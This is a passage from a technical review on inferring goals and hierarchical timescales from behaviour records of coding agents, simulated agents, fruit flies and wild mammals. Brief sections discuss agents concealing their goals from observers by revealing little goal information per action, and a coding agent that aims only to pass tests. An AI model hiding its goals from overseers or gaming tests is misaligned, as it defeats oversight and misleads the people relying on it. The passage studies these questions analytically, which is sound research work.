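As the text-editor example showed, a bend can also come from two processes that have nothing to do with each other. Such processes can even reproduce the coding agent's curve exactly. Suppose that a log records only how long each step takes. Debugging steps take longer than profiling steps, and all steps take longer when the server is busy. The agent chooses its options by coin toss, and the server switches between busy and quiet with probability 0.001 per step. When independent effects add up, the correlation of the total is a weighted average of their separate correlations, with weights given by their shares of the variance. If the options account for 64% of the variance, the correlation is

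0.64 × 0.9^τ + 0.36 × 0.998^τ,

which is the formula for the agent whose goal governed its options. As before, a separate log of the options would reveal the difference.

Adding many processes together can produce a power law even when no hierarchy connects them. *Fractional integration and cointegration* (Hualde and Nielsen, 2022), a review of long memory in economic data, describes a result that Granger published in 1980. He summed many independent series whose correlations decayed exponentially at different rates, and found that the correlation of the total decayed as a power law.

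Gradual change within a run has a similar effect. Costa, Sridhar and colleagues (2023), in *Fluctuating landscapes and heavy tails in animal behavior*, studied 12 roundworms that explored a plate for 35 minutes, alternating between moving fairly straight and bouts of turning. A model with constant probabilities reproduced the correlations over about ten seconds but missed the longer ones. When the researchers let the model's parameters change slowly over the recording, it reproduced the longer correlations too. The worms were gradually turning less often, as worms do when they have been away from food for a while.

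A mutant strain that did not adapt in this way lost its correlations within a minute. This supports the explanation, but the mutants were on a patch of food and the normal worms were not, so the two groups differed in surroundings as well as in the gene. It is also unclear whether to call the slow change a goal, because it can be described well either as "search further away" or as a chemical signal that fades after the last meal.

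A coding agent could drift for equally simple reasons. Suppose it spends 80% of its time debugging at the start of a 5,000-step run and 20% at the end, declining steadily as it runs out of bugs to fix. Measured around the run's own average, the slow part of the correlation starts at 0.12 and falls to 0.09 by lag 500. An observer who fitted an exponential to those lags would report a slow process with a decay time of about 2,000 steps. The drift becomes visible only at much longer lags, where the correlation reaches zero near lag 1,800 and then turns negative because early and late steps lie on opposite sides of the average. Even this is not conclusive, because Costa and colleagues show that a randomly changing slow process also produces false negative correlations if it lasts about as long as the recording.

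Economists and statisticians have faced the same difficulty for decades. *Detecting long-range dependence for time-varying linear models* (2021) uses the standard term "spurious long memory" for cases where trends or sudden shifts make a short-memory process look like a long-memory one. Some tests check for particular alternatives, such as the one in *On discriminating between long-range dependence and changes in mean* (2006) for a short-memory process whose mean jumps at certain points. But *The Long Memory of Order Flow in the Foreign Exchange Spot Market* (2015) points out that no test can rule out every unknown kind of change. Diebold and Inoue, whose work Hualde and Nielsen review, argue that in the settings they studied, structural change and long memory are two labels for the same phenomenon. Treating them as equivalent may be good enough for forecasting, where only the pattern matters,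 but not for determining whether an agent has a goal.

### Hierarchical behaviour from a flat network

An agent's behaviour can also have nested timescales when nothing in its design has levels. Botvinick and Plaut (2004), in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, trained a small recurrent network, whose internal state at each step feeds into the next, to make instant coffee and tea in a simulated kitchen. The network had a single internal layer of 50 units. At each step it received the features of the object it was looking at and the object it was holding, and it chose an action such as "pick up", "pour" or "look at the spoon". The coffee task took 37 steps and had four versions, which differed in where the sugar came from and whether it was added before the cream. The tea task took 20 steps and had two versions.

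The network learned to do all six without errors. When there was an instruction to make coffee or tea, it appeared only on the first step, so the network had to carry the information from then on. This matters in the sugar subtask because adding sugar from a packet involves the same sights and actions in both tasks, but only coffee may still need cream afterwards.

Botvinick and Plaut found no unit or group of units that stood for "make coffee" or "add sugar". As the network added sugar, its internal state followed nearly the same path in both tasks, shifting slightly depending on the drink. The same 50 units represented the current step, the subtask and the overall task at once. An observer of the actions could correctly infer that something lasted for the whole task, but would be mistaken to conclude that a separate component held the top-level goal and issued subgoals.

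Researchers dispute whether the network had goals at all. Cooper and Shallice (2006), in *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*, compared it with their own model, which has explicit levels, and argued that goals must be distinct and play a causal role. Botvinick and Plaut (2006), in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On*, replied that the critics had mistaken superficial details of the implementation for fundamental problems. *A reinforcement model of sequential routine action* also criticizes the network for failing to explain why human behaviour is directed at goals, and proposes training with rewards instead. This criticism has some force, because the network learned to reproduce sequences that the researchers gave it, and its success doesn't show that it would look for another way to sweeten the coffee if the usual one failed.

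Other networks produce long-range dependence from data that contain no goals. Shen (2019), in *Mutual Information Scaling and Expressive Power of Sequence Models*, trained several kinds of network on artificial binary sequences whose mutual information decayed as a power law. A single-layer transformer of width 16, which can directly consult every earlier symbol in its window, reproduced the power law quite well. Simple recurrent networks produced exponential decay instead. For long short-term memory networks, which have a more elaborate recurrent design, Shen found it hard to tell the two kinds of decay apart once the network had more than eight units. The shape of a decay curve therefore depends partly on the network's design and its training sequences.

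### Goals that never change

Many agents keep one goal for a whole run, as their users often want. In that case, a decay curve measured around the run's own average has only the fast part.

The goal shows up in the curve only when an observer pools runs with different goals and measures deviations from their common average, and it then appears as a plateau. The pooled covariance at any lag is the average covariance within runs plus the variance of the runs' own averages. That variance is the same at every lag, so it remains after the within-run covariance has decayed. Repair runs average 0.6 and speed runs −0.6, so with equal numbers of each, the plateau is at 0.36.

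But this plateau measures only how much the runs differ, whatever the reason. Suppose every agent has the same goal, but half of them run on a model whose training favoured debugging and half on one whose training favoured profiling. If the models debug 80% and 20% of the time, the plateau is again 0.36. Differences between the programs the agents work on would also produce a plateau. Costa and colleagues make a similar point about animals by treating individuality as a slow process that lasts much longer than the recording. Researchers have since separated individual differences from long memory in recordings of fruit flies.

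A decay curve can plateau even when all runs start the same way. For example, an agent could make each choice by copying a random entry from a list, then adding that choice to the list. If the list begins with one entry for debugging and one for profiling, early random choices strongly affect later ones, and the share of debugging settles at a level that could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Across many runs, any two choices within a run have a correlation of one third, however far apart they are. Language-model agents usually see a record of their own earlier actions, so an agent that tends to repeat itself could produce a plateau without any lasting goal.

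### How much data a slow process needs

Suppose that the slow variable really is a goal, and that it flips often enough to show up within a run. There may still be too little data to measure it. Successive steps give almost the same information about a process that changes slowly, so the number of steps greatly overstates the size of the sample. For an average over N steps, the equivalent number of independent samples is

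N_eff = N / (1 + 2 Σ ρ(τ)),

where ρ(τ) is the correlation at lag τ and the sum runs over all positive lags. For the coding agent's goal, with ρ(τ) = 0.998^τ, the denominator is 999, which is about twice the decay time of 500 steps. A run of 5,000 steps therefore contains about five independent samples of the goal. For a fast process with ρ(τ) = 0.9^τ, the denominator is only 19, and the same run contains about 263.

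The goal flips only five times on average in 5,000 steps, which is too few to estimate its decay time well, even for an observer who could see the goal directly. About one run in eight has two flips or fewer. The decay time is half the average time between flips, so three flips would give an estimate of 833 steps, and seven would give 357. Reducing the typical error to 10% would take about 100 flips, or 100,000 steps.

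An observer who sees only the options gets less reliable estimates. At lag 500, the true correlation is 0.13, but by the usual approximation for long lags, the typical error in an estimate from one 5,000-step run is about 0.12. Chance alone would produce about 0.011 bits of apparent mutual information, compared with a true value of 0.013. Measuring the correlation around the run's own average also lowers the expected estimate to about 0.07. Using twenty such runs and measuring around their common average would avoid most of this bias and reduce the typical error to about 0.03.

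Short records also make it hard to identify the shape of the curve. Hualde and Nielsen describe a well-known problem with processes that keep nearly all of their value from one step to the next. The correlation in these processes fades exponentially, but in a finite sample they look like processes with true long memory, and standard methods overestimate their long memory. The coding agent's goal is one of these processes, since it keeps 99.8% of its correlation at each step. In a run of this length, one slow goal could be indistinguishable from a tree of many goals.

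### Interventions that separate the explanations

More data would reduce the errors, but would not show whether the slow variable is a goal, because some alternative explanations predict exactly the same record. An experimenter can distinguish these explanations by changing one thing and holding the rest fixed.

| Intervention | Slow variable is a goal | Slow variable is the environment | Agents differ in fixed ways |
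|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the environment constant | Long-range dependence remains | It disappears | The plateau remains |
| Make the environment change very quickly | Long-range dependence remains | It disappears | The plateau remains |
| Change the assigned goal during a run | Choices of options change | No effect | No effect |
| Use copies of one agent with one goal, in varied environments | It disappears | It remains | The plateau disappears |

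For the coding agent, keeping the environment constant could mean giving it the same mix of crash and slowness reports throughout. The table assumes that the agent's goal does not depend on the environment. If the agent adopts repair as its goal because it has seen many crash reports, a constant mix would also stop the goal from changing, so the experimenter would have to set the goal directly.

Changing the goal directly also solves much of the data problem, because the experimenter no longer has to wait for the goal to flip. A change every 100 steps on average gives about 50 changes in a 5,000-step run instead of five. Within 20 steps of a change from repair to speed, the share of debugging should fall from 80% to about 27%, which is 88% of the way to its new level of 20%. The remaining delay is due to options that were already running. The changes should come at random times so that they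 don't coincide with gradual drift.

When agents and goals both differ, the experimenter can separate their effects by giving every goal to every agent. Suppose there are two agents and two goals, and that the choice of each raises or lowers the average by 0.3. The four combinations then average 0.6, 0, 0 and −0.6, which gives a plateau of 0.18. Among runs of a single agent the plateau is 0.09, so the goal accounts for half of the total.

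A response to a new instruction still doesn't prove that the agent has a goal in Cooper and Shallice's fuller sense. Botvinick and Plaut's network would pass this test if the instruction came at the start, since it made tea when told to. Interruptions can reveal more about how an agent keeps track of its task. Botvinick and Bylsma (2005) repeatedly interrupted people who were making coffee, and confirmed a prediction about how an interruption's effect depends on where in a subtask it falls. The result favoured some models of sequential behaviour over others, and observing uninterrupted coffee-making might never have distinguished them.

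Blocking an agent's usual method is a more direct test for a goal. An experimenter could remove the profiling tool from an agent assigned to make a program faster. If the agent has only learned to respond to the word "faster" with profiling commands, it will probably keep trying them or stop. If it is trying to make the program faster, it should find another way to locate the slow parts, such as adding timers to the code.

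## Simulated agents: how much goal information each action uses

A decay curve compares actions with other actions, so it gives only indirect evidence about a goal. In a simulation, researchers assign the goal and can measure how much it affects each action. The effect varies widely from step to step. An agent halfway down a corridor would usually take the same next step under many different goals, but its choice at the next junction may depend entirely on the goal.

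In *What Do You Want to do Today?*, Van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv (2010) introduced relevant goal information, the least information about its goal that an agent needs in a given state to choose its action well. They reasoned that brains use a lot of energy (about 20% of the body's total in humans), so organisms should have evolved to process little more information than they need.

### Habits and departures from them

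Let G be the goal, S the agent's state and A its action. The quantity I(G;A|S) is the mutual information between goal and action for an observer who already knows the state. It is zero if the agent acts the same way under every goal, and with four possible actions it cannot exceed 2 bits. Van Dijk and colleagues look for the policy that minimizes

I(G;A|S) − β E[U(S,G,A)],

where U is the future reward that the agent can expect from an action, E denotes an average, and β sets how many bits a unit of reward is worth. A very large β gives the best-performing policy that uses the least goal information. A smaller β sacrifices some reward to save information. If U is held fixed, the solution is

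π(a|s,g) ∝ p(a|s) e^(βU(s,g,a)),

where p(a|s) is how often the agent takes action a in state s, averaged over all goals. The agent therefore follows a habit and departs from it only where the goal makes enough difference to the reward. Changing the policy also changes the rewards to expect later, so the algorithm alternates between updating the two.

For example, suppose an agent is at a fork, its goal is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and only the correct turn earns a reward. Always turning correctly takes 1 bit of goal information, but half a bit is enough to turn correctly 89% of the time.

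### Six rooms

The researchers found a similar trade-off in a grid world with six rooms. Every cell in the rooms was equally likely to be the goal. The agent could move north, east, south or west, and its reward for arriving shrank by 10% with each extra step. The agent still earned close to 90% of the maximum reward when it used about half as much goal information as the best policy.

Under the best policy, the agent needed the most goal information near the centre of the building, where the goal could be in any direction, and less in remote cells, where the goal was usually in the same direction. The need also peaked locally in front of doorways, sometimes several cells away, and especially where routes to different doorways crossed. The agent often needed less information in the doorways themselves than in the cells around them, because only two moves are useful in a doorway.

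A high total doesn't show whether the agent is using the same part of its goal as before or a different part. The researchers therefore also measured new goal information,

I(G; A_t | A_0, …, A_(t−1), s_t),

which is what the current action reveals about the goal beyond what the earlier actions and the current location already reveal. Two cells with almost the same total could differ clearly on this measure, with much more new information at the one in front of a doorway. New information was greatest at doorways and corners. The calculation used histories of at most five steps, so it shows where the agent starts using a piece of goal information but not how long it continues to use it.

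Van Dijk and colleagues define subgoals by these transitions. An agent achieves a subgoal when a part of its goal that it had not yet taken into account starts to guide its actions. A foraging bee, for example, at first needs to know only which patch to fly to, and has to choose among the flowers once it gets there.

This definition does not assume in advance that subgoals are doorways or other bottlenecks. But it requires the change to be "significant" without giving a threshold, and which states count as subgoals depends on which goals are possible. If every possible goal were in one room with a single door, the agent would need no goal information outside that room, and the other doorways would no longer be subgoals.

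### Using a goal one part at a time

Suppose a building has four rooms of eight cells each, and the goal is equally likely to be any of the 32 cells. Identifying the goal takes 5 bits, of which 2 select the room and 3 select the cell. The agent starts in a hall with four doors. Behind each door, a six-step corridor leads to a room, where three left-or-right turns lead to one of the eight cells.

| Step | Action | New goal information in bits | Total revealed so far in bits |
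|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose a door | 2 | 2 |
| 2–7 | Walk along the corridor | 0 | 2 |
| 8 | Make the first turn | 1 | 3 |
| 9 | Make the second turn | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | Make the third turn | 1 | 5 |

The subgoal of reaching room 3 is the first 2 bits of the top-level goal, and the agent can forget those bits once it is in the corridor. The agent still has a goal in the corridor, but someone who saw only its six steps forward, and not where it was, would learn nothing about where it was going.

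The choice of door and the turns in the room depend on different parts of the same goal. Because all 32 cells are equally likely, the mutual information between the door and the turns is zero bits. Comparing these choices would show no long-range dependence, even though a single unchanging goal determined all of them.

Unlike the agent in the building, the coding agent that switched between debugging and profiling had one bit of its goal (repair or speed) that influenced every choice, so its decay curve had a slow part. A lasting goal makes distant actions depend on each other only if the agent keeps using the same part of the goal, or if the parts it uses are related. For example, if goals in rooms 1 and 2 were always on the left, and goals in rooms 3 and 4 always on the right, the choice of door and the first turn would share one bit. An agent fixing the date on invoices may be more like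 the agent in the building, since it uses the word "invoices" to choose a folder and "date" once it is reading the code inside.

### Loading and dropping parts of a goal

Van Dijk's *Informational Constraints and Organisation of Behaviour* (2013) separates the complete goal, which lasts for the whole task, from a small working memory that holds the part in use. In one simulated building, identifying the goal took 9.4 bits, equivalent to roughly 680 equally likely cells. The best policy used an average of 1.06 bits of goal information per action.

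He then measured how much goal information the agent had to load at each cell and how much it could drop. Both amounts were high around doorways, where the agent no longer needs to know which doorway to use and starts to need the goal's position in the room. At crossing points the agent also loaded new information, but the amount it could drop did not peak, so the agent was adding detail to its current aim rather than replacing it, as it does at a doorway. However, the measure of what the agent can drop is based only on its current action, so it may include information that the agent will need again later.

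A working memory must also keep the right kind of information. All 32 cells in the four-room building are ten steps from the start, so an agent that remembered only the distance to its goal could not choose a door. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) makes the same argument using a fork where two equally distant goals require opposite turns.

Van Dijk also calculated how an agent should group its goals if it could store only a few labels. With six labels in a six-room building, the groups matched the rooms closely. He called such groups natural abstractions, years before Wentworth used the term. To choose the number of labels, he used the ratio of the information the labels captured to the most they could capture. This ratio favoured the true number of rooms in three regular buildings, but favoured seven groups in an irregular building with six rooms. Because each cell had exactly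 one label, the ratio is highest when the groups are equal in size. This gives rooms of equal size an advantage, so the match with the number of rooms is weaker evidence than it appears.

Van Dijk's thesis comes closest to addressing nested timescales in its plans for future work. An agent repeating a sequence of moves needs a fast-changing memory of its place in the sequence and a more stable memory of which path it is on. He thought separating the two within his framework would be difficult, and left the problem open.

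### Whether saving information favours hierarchy

An earlier paper, *Hierarchical Behaviours* (Van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv, 2009), tested whether an agent that saves information has any reason to use levels. It measured information about the agent's location instead of its goal, which stayed the same throughout. An agent without levels needed 1.27 bits per step. In a two-level agent, the upper level chose one of two options at each step, and the lower level used that option and the location to choose an action. When the researchers minimized only the total information, the upper level stopped doing anything. When they also penalized the level that needed the most information, the agent used both levels, with 0.83 bits at the upper and 0.98 at the lower. Each level processed less information than the agent without levels, but the total was higher.

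When the agent kept each option for two steps in a smaller, two-room world, the total was 0.97 bits per step, compared with 1.03 without levels. The saving came from holding an option over time, which gives an agent some reason to have a slower level as well as a fast one. But a 6% saving in a tiny environment is weak support, and the researchers described their results as preliminary.

Two papers from 2011 extended the approach. *Grounding subgoals in information transitions* (van Dijk and Polani, 2011) builds options automatically from the states where an agent needs new goal information. *Look-Ahead Relevant Information* (van Dijk and Polani, 2011) extends the original measure beyond one action at a time, since a longer route with fewer difficult turns, for example, may require less information overall. It adds the information an agent can expect to need later to the information it needs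 in its current state, but it measures information about the environment, not the goal.

### Neural networks that use their goals sparingly

These calculations work for small grids. *INFOBOT* (Goyal, Islam and colleagues, 2019) applied the same idea to agents controlled by neural networks, training them to maximize reward minus β I(A;G|S). Estimating this penalty directly can be impractical, so one part of the network turned the goal and state into a code, and another part chose an action from the code and the state. The action cannot contain more information about the goal than the code does, so limiting the goal information in the code also limits it in the action.

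Goyal and colleagues call an agent's average behaviour across goals its default policy, and they call the states where the agent departs from that policy decision states. They distinguish decision states from bottlenecks with the example of a T-shaped maze with a goal at each end of the top bar. Every cell in this maze is a bottleneck, but only the junction is a decision state.

In one experiment, researchers trained agents to find an object in small rooms and tested them in two sizes of larger room. Agents with the penalty succeeded 81% and 61% of the time, compared with 56% and 36% for a standard agent. The same network without the penalty succeeded 44% and 24% of the time, so the network's design does not explain the improvement. The researchers also gave new agents a bonus for visiting decision states. These agents succeeded 85% of the time in five-room mazes, compared with 54% for the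 best alternative, although two other methods did slightly better in three-room mazes. The results are good evidence that the penalty helps agents deal with new environments, but they don't show that agents trained without it also use their goals mainly at junctions.

Modhe, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2021) later identified subgoals without assigning goals during training. They looked for states where an agent needs a lot of information about which option it is following.

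A network may also learn to ignore its goal without any penalty. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) examines networks that learn by imitating recorded actions. A goal many steps away usually reveals little about the next action, so a network trained on many distant goals gains little from using them. The researchers measured how much the network's action changed when the goal changed slightly, and found that this sensitivity collapsed. In a corridor, such a network could look exactly like one still pursuing its goal, and the difference would appear at the next junction.

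### Concealing a goal by using it sparingly

Mutual information is symmetric, so I(G;A|S) also measures how much an observer who knows the state learns about the goal from one action. Van Dijk and colleagues point out that an agent that minimizes this information also reveals as little as possible about its goal, even if it isn't trying to hide it. Suppose one goal is four cells north, and another is four cells north and four east. Going north first is efficient for both, and an agent that always does so reveals nothing about which goal it has for four steps. If it went east first when it had the second goal, it would reveal that goal immediately.

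This also keeps options open, since an agent whose goal changed during those four steps would have wasted no moves. The agent eventually has to commit, and relevant goal information peaks in the cells where it does. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) uses the term "critical decision points" for states where different goals require different actions. An observer can identify the goal from one move if four goals each require a different move, but learns nothing if all four require a move to the right.

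Goyal and colleagues describe work by Strouse and others that trained agents to share or hide their intentions by adjusting how much goal information each action uses.

### Goals that behaviour cannot distinguish

An agent that hides its goal at each step may still reveal it over a whole run. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) studies goal revelation, its term for the mutual information between a person's goal and the full sequence of states that follows. The mathematics does not require the agent to be a person.

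If no sequence of states can satisfy two goals at once, an agent must reveal some information about its goal to succeed reliably. With two equally likely goals, an agent that achieves each 90% of the time must reveal at least 0.53 bits on average. But revealing information about the goal does not guarantee success. Suppose a control panel produces the outcome a person wants 90% of the time and otherwise fails in the same way for both goals. The outcome then reveals 0.9 bits about the goal. If someone swaps the wires so that each goal leads to the other's outcome, an observer who knows about the swap still learns 0.9 bits, but the person never succeeds.

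Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also separate two reasons why a goal can stay hidden. They put goals in the same behaviour class if the agent would act identically under them in every situation that can arise. Writing Z for the class and ξ for the sequence of states,

H(G|ξ) = H(G|Z) + H(Z|ξ),

where H is the uncertainty that remains, in bits. The first term on the right is aliasing, when different goals produce the same behaviour. The second is ambiguity, when different behaviours produce states that an observer cannot tell apart. If a hundred goals produce only two behaviours, for example, even a perfect record can reveal at most one of the 6.6 bits needed to identify the goal.

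In simulations with random one-step environments, five possible goals and eight actions, an observer started with 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the goal. Seeing the outcome removed 0.50 bits on average. Ambiguity accounted for 1.69 bits of the remaining uncertainty and aliasing for 0.14. Most of the uncertainty remained because the observer saw only the outcome. In these environments the action identifies the behaviour class, so an observer with a log of actions would be left with only the 0.14 bits due to aliasing.

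Observing an agent for longer removes some aliasing. In the four-room building, the 32 goals produce only four behaviours during the first seven steps, so an observer can learn at most 2 bits about the goal. The agent's turns inside the room then distinguish the goals that remain. In other cases, the record never distinguishes the goals. A coding agent that aims to put the right date on invoices and one that aims only to pass the tests may make exactly the same edits if the tests check the date properly. Their goals belong to the same class as long as no situation arises in which the two agents would act differently.

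These results assume that the goal stays fixed while the agent is observed, and the number of bits depends on which goals the observer considers possible and how likely each one is. An observer who never considered that the agent might only want to pass the tests could become certain that it wants the right date. A faulty test that passes only with yesterday's date would distinguish the two goals, because agents with different goals would then have to make different edits.

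## Recordings of animal behaviour and brain activity

Researchers assign goals to simulated agents, but to study an animal's goals they have to start from its behaviour. In every species covered here where researchers have checked, behaviour has a much longer memory than its step-to-step transitions suggest. The source of that memory is harder to establish, even with brain recordings.

### The long memory of fruit flies

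The most thoroughly analysed recordings come from *Predictability and hierarchy in Drosophila behavior* (Berman, Bialek and Shaevitz, 2016). The researchers filmed 59 male fruit flies for an hour each in a largely featureless dish, at 100 frames per second. A program sorted the movements into 117 recurring actions, such as grooming the right wing or walking with a particular gait, without using predefined categories. The recordings contained about 640,000 transitions between actions, or nearly 11,000 per fly. The researchers counted lags in transitions rather than seconds.

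In the recordings, a fly's present action still helped predict its behaviour 1,000 transitions later. If each action depended only on the one before it, the table of one-step transition probabilities would determine how this predictive power decayed. The longest decay time implied by that table was 29 transitions, so the present action should have been almost useless for predicting behaviour 100 transitions later. The rate of decay also fell by nearly two orders of magnitude as the lag grew. Berman and colleagues concluded that flies have hidden internal states that carry memory across at least 1,000 transitions. They put this at about 20 minutes, although the average pace of the recordings would make it five or six.

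The researchers presented no stimuli, so a changing environment is a less likely explanation here than it was for the coding agent, which had a queue of user reports. Gradual change within the flies is harder to rule out, because they had only five minutes to get used to the dish before filming began, and some may have taken much longer to settle down.

Alba, Berman and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring a strongly non–Markovian animal behavior*, simplified the same recordings by dividing the actions into two groups. They chose the division that preserved the most information from one action to the next, without considering longer lags. One group contained fairly rapid movements and the other walking and idling. In a Markov chain with these two groups, the correlation would have a decay time of about 8 transitions, but in the recordings it was still measurable at about 1,000.

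The memory faded gradually, with no sign of distinct timescales. Alba and colleagues could predict which group a fly was in at a given moment from a model in which every other moment influences that one, and the influence falls as the inverse square of the lag. A model with hidden states would need an effectively infinite number of them to reproduce this pattern exactly. A few could roughly match it over an hour, but the result is still far from the coding agent's curve, which has a single bend.

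### Broad groups of actions that contain narrower ones

Berman and colleagues did find a hierarchy in these flies, but they found it by grouping actions, not from the shape of the decay. Let S(n) be the fly's action after n transitions and Z the group that contains it. They looked for the groups that maximize

I(Z; S(n+τ)) − β I(Z; S(n)),

where the first term is how well the group predicts the action τ transitions later, and β is the price of keeping more detail about the present action. They did this for 2 to 25 groups and for 81 lags between 1 and 5,000 transitions. With six groups, the actions separated into idling, slow movements, walking and running, and movements of the front, the rear and the side legs. Fine groups helped to predict the near future, while coarse ones were sufficient for the distant future.

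Standard hierarchical clustering always produces a tree, whatever the data. Here the program worked out each number of groups separately, so nothing forced the groups in a finer division to fit inside those of a coarser one. They mostly did fit, because a new group usually came from splitting an existing one. The researchers measured this with an index of "treeness",

T = (H_f − H_b) / H_f.

H_f is the uncertainty, in bits, about which path an action takes from the coarsest grouping to the finest. H_b is the uncertainty about the path back up from a given group at the finest level. In a perfect tree, every small group has only one parent, so H_b is zero and T is 1.

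For example, suppose a set of actions divides into two equal groups and then into four. If each of the two groups splits in half, H_f is 2 bits and T is 1. If each of the four groups instead takes half its actions from each of the original two, H_f is 3 bits, H_b is 1 bit and T is still 0.67. Even thorough mixing gives a T well above zero, so the value is hard to interpret without a comparison. The flies' groups were much more tree-like than random ones, even for lags of thousands of transitions.

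This containment is closer to a test of nested timescales than slow decay is, because slow decay can come from a process that does not govern the faster ones. If a fly has a lasting state in which it grooms its front end, that state makes a set of front-leg movements likely, and the fly switches quickly among them. Movements that predict similar behaviour in the distant future then also tend to follow each other, so the broad group contains the narrow ones. If the fly's pace instead changes slowly while it switches quickly between parts of its body, independently of pace, the best two groups for predicting the distant future would be brisk and sluggish movements. The best groups for predicting the next few actions might then be front and rear movements, each of which would include both brisk and sluggish ones.

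However, the treeness index compares groupings at a single lag, so it might not detect that kind of mismatch. Comparing the best groups at short lags with the best groups at long lags would be a stronger test. A Markov chain with no hidden states could also score highly on the index if its transition table had small blocks inside larger ones. The flies' one-step transition table already has a block structure, so the evidence for a lasting hidden state comes from the long memory in their behaviour. The nesting of small groups inside larger ones shows how the actions are organized around that state.

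Containment can also miss a real goal. The coding agent debugs and profiles under both of its goals, so no grouping of those two options would separate the repair goal from the speed goal. The method works best when each slow state has its own set of actions, but an agent will often use the same actions for different long-lasting goals.

### Separating long memory from individual differences

As in the pooled coding runs, lasting differences between individuals can look like long memory. A very long memory can also make flies with identical habits seem to differ, because an hour may be too short to reveal each fly's usual habits. Bialek and Shaevitz (2023), in *Long time scales, individual differences, and scale invariance in animal behavior*, found a way to separate the two effects in recordings of the same 59 flies.

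They took a random window of length T from each fly's recording and calculated the share of time that the fly spent on each action. They then calculated how much these shares varied between flies, added up the variance over all the actions, and repeated this for windows of different lengths. If the flies have the same habits and short memories, the variance shrinks in proportion to 1/T, like the error in any average of independent samples. If each fly's correlations fade as τ^(−2Δ), the variance shrinks more slowly, as T^(−2Δ). Real differences between flies don't shrink at all. The variance should therefore follow

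V(T) = A (t₀/T)^(2Δ) + B,

where t₀ is the length of one video frame, A is the size of the part that shrinks, and B is the variance due to lasting individual differences.

The fit was excellent from seconds to an hour, nearly three orders of magnitude, with Δ = 0.180 ± 0.005. At this exponent, a window ten times as long reduces the shrinking part of the variance to 44% of its previous value, compared with 10% if memory were short. Individual differences accounted for less than 1% of the total variance in behaviour. Taking the hour-long averages at face value would have overestimated these differences several-fold. The flies came from an inbred laboratory stock, so wild animals could easily differ more from one another.

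Bialek and Shaevitz obtained almost the same Δ in two other ways, getting 0.181 from the third power of the differences between flies and 0.179 from the variance for pairs of successive states. They argue that this agreement counts against a simple mixture of independent processes, like Granger's sums of economic series, and suggest that a single process without any characteristic timescale controls the behaviour. Whatever the cause, the flies have no wide gap between fast and slow processes. A search for timescale separation alone would therefore have missed the hierarchy of actions that Berman and colleagues found in the same recordings.

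### Meerkats, coatis and hyenas

For *Behavioral sequences across multiple animal species in the wild share common structural features*, Minasandra, Grout and colleagues (2025) put collars with motion sensors on 15 wild meerkats, 9 white-nosed coatis and 5 spotted hyenas. They recorded each animal for between 2 and 47 days, although the coatis' sensors ran continuously for only three hours a day. Software then labelled the animals' behaviour every second, or every three seconds for the hyenas. The labels were coarse. The software classed hyenas as lying with the head down, lying with the head up, standing, walking or running, and coatis only as more active or less active.

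In all three species, mutual information faded as a truncated power law,

I(τ) ∝ τ^(−α) e^(−λτ),

which behaves like a power law at short lags and like an exponential at long ones. The average exponent α was 0.195 for meerkats, 0.158 for coatis and 0.187 for hyenas. The exponential part took over at about 1,000 seconds in meerkats and coatis, and at about 3,000 seconds in hyenas. This cut-off is a characteristic timescale, but there was no second, faster one for it to be separate from.

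The three mammals' exponents resemble each other, but their match with the 0.180 that Bialek and Shaevitz found in flies looks like a coincidence. Minasandra and colleagues call the values strikingly similar, but the mammals' exponents describe how mutual information decays, while 0.180 is Δ, and the flies' correlations decay with an exponent of 2Δ, or 0.36. When both are small, mutual information decays with about twice the exponent of correlation, so the flies' exponent for mutual information would be about 0.72 at long lags.

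To test whether step-to-step habits alone could explain the long memory, the researchers made 30 surrogate sequences for each animal. These artificial sequences keep the step-to-step statistics of the real record but destroy any longer-range structure. Each one began with the animal's first recorded behaviour. To choose each later behaviour, the program found every moment in the real record when the animal was doing the same thing as in the current step, picked one at random, and copied what the animal did next. Mutual information faded much faster in the surrogates than in the real records.

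The coding agent would pass the same test, because surrogates of its record of options would have a correlation of about 0.035 at lag 50, compared with 0.33 in the actual record. The agent that had no goal and worked through a queue of reports would also pass, because its options have exactly the same statistics. The test can rule out the possibility that behaviour has no memory beyond the present action, but it can't identify the source of the memory.

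The study also measured hazard functions, which give the probability that a bout of behaviour is about to end, given how long it has already lasted. A hazard function is flat if the bout is equally likely to end at every step, as in the surrogates. It fell for every behaviour, individual and species that Minasandra and colleagues could measure. For example, the longer a hyena had been walking, the less likely it was to stop in the next few seconds. They had expected the function to rise in most cases, since an animal that has been eating for a while should be closer to being full.

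A long-lasting goal can produce a falling hazard. When the coding agent starts a stretch of debugging, its goal is equally likely to be repair or speed, and it has a 5% chance of switching to profiling at the next step. If it is still debugging 50 steps later, the goal is almost certainly repair, and the chance of a switch is 2.2%. The hazard falls because the observer has learned which goal the agent is likely to have, not because debugging has become more persistent. The agent with the queue would have the same falling hazard.

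Minasandra and colleagues offer two explanations, neither of which requires a hierarchy of goals. One is positive feedback, in which doing something makes an animal more likely to continue. This feedback could come from other animals, since all three species are social. When the researchers simulated animals that had no memory but reinforced each other's behaviour, the hazard fell. The other explanation is a mixture of memoryless processes with different timescales. How long an animal tends to walk or rest could depend on the time of day, its habitat, its physiology or its purpose. A hyena, for example, might walk to find food, to find a mate or to return to its den. A hierarchy of goals would be one version of this second explanation, but the collars recorded nothing that could distinguish it from other versions.

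Only some mixtures would fit the data. In the researchers' simulations, a truncated power law best described the durations produced by about a third of random mixtures of three memoryless processes. A complete account would also have to explain why such different animals had such similar exponents.

Mistakes in the automatic labels could create the same pattern, because a single wrong label splits a long bout into two shorter ones. In simulations with moderate error rates, such errors made exponentially distributed durations look like a truncated power law. But they could explain the real data only if the animals had kept up a single behaviour for as long as 11 days.

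### How surroundings and experience change the slow states

Varying an animal's surroundings can show how much of the slow structure depends on them. In *Uncovering multiscale structure in the variability of larval zebrafish navigation*, Sridhar, Vergassola and colleagues (2024) analysed recordings of 463 young zebrafish, made in conditions including light, darkness and the presence of prey. These fish swim in short bursts. The researchers built a Markov model in which each state was a sequence of five bursts, so that it included some of the recent past, and used the model's eigenvalues to find the slowest patterns.

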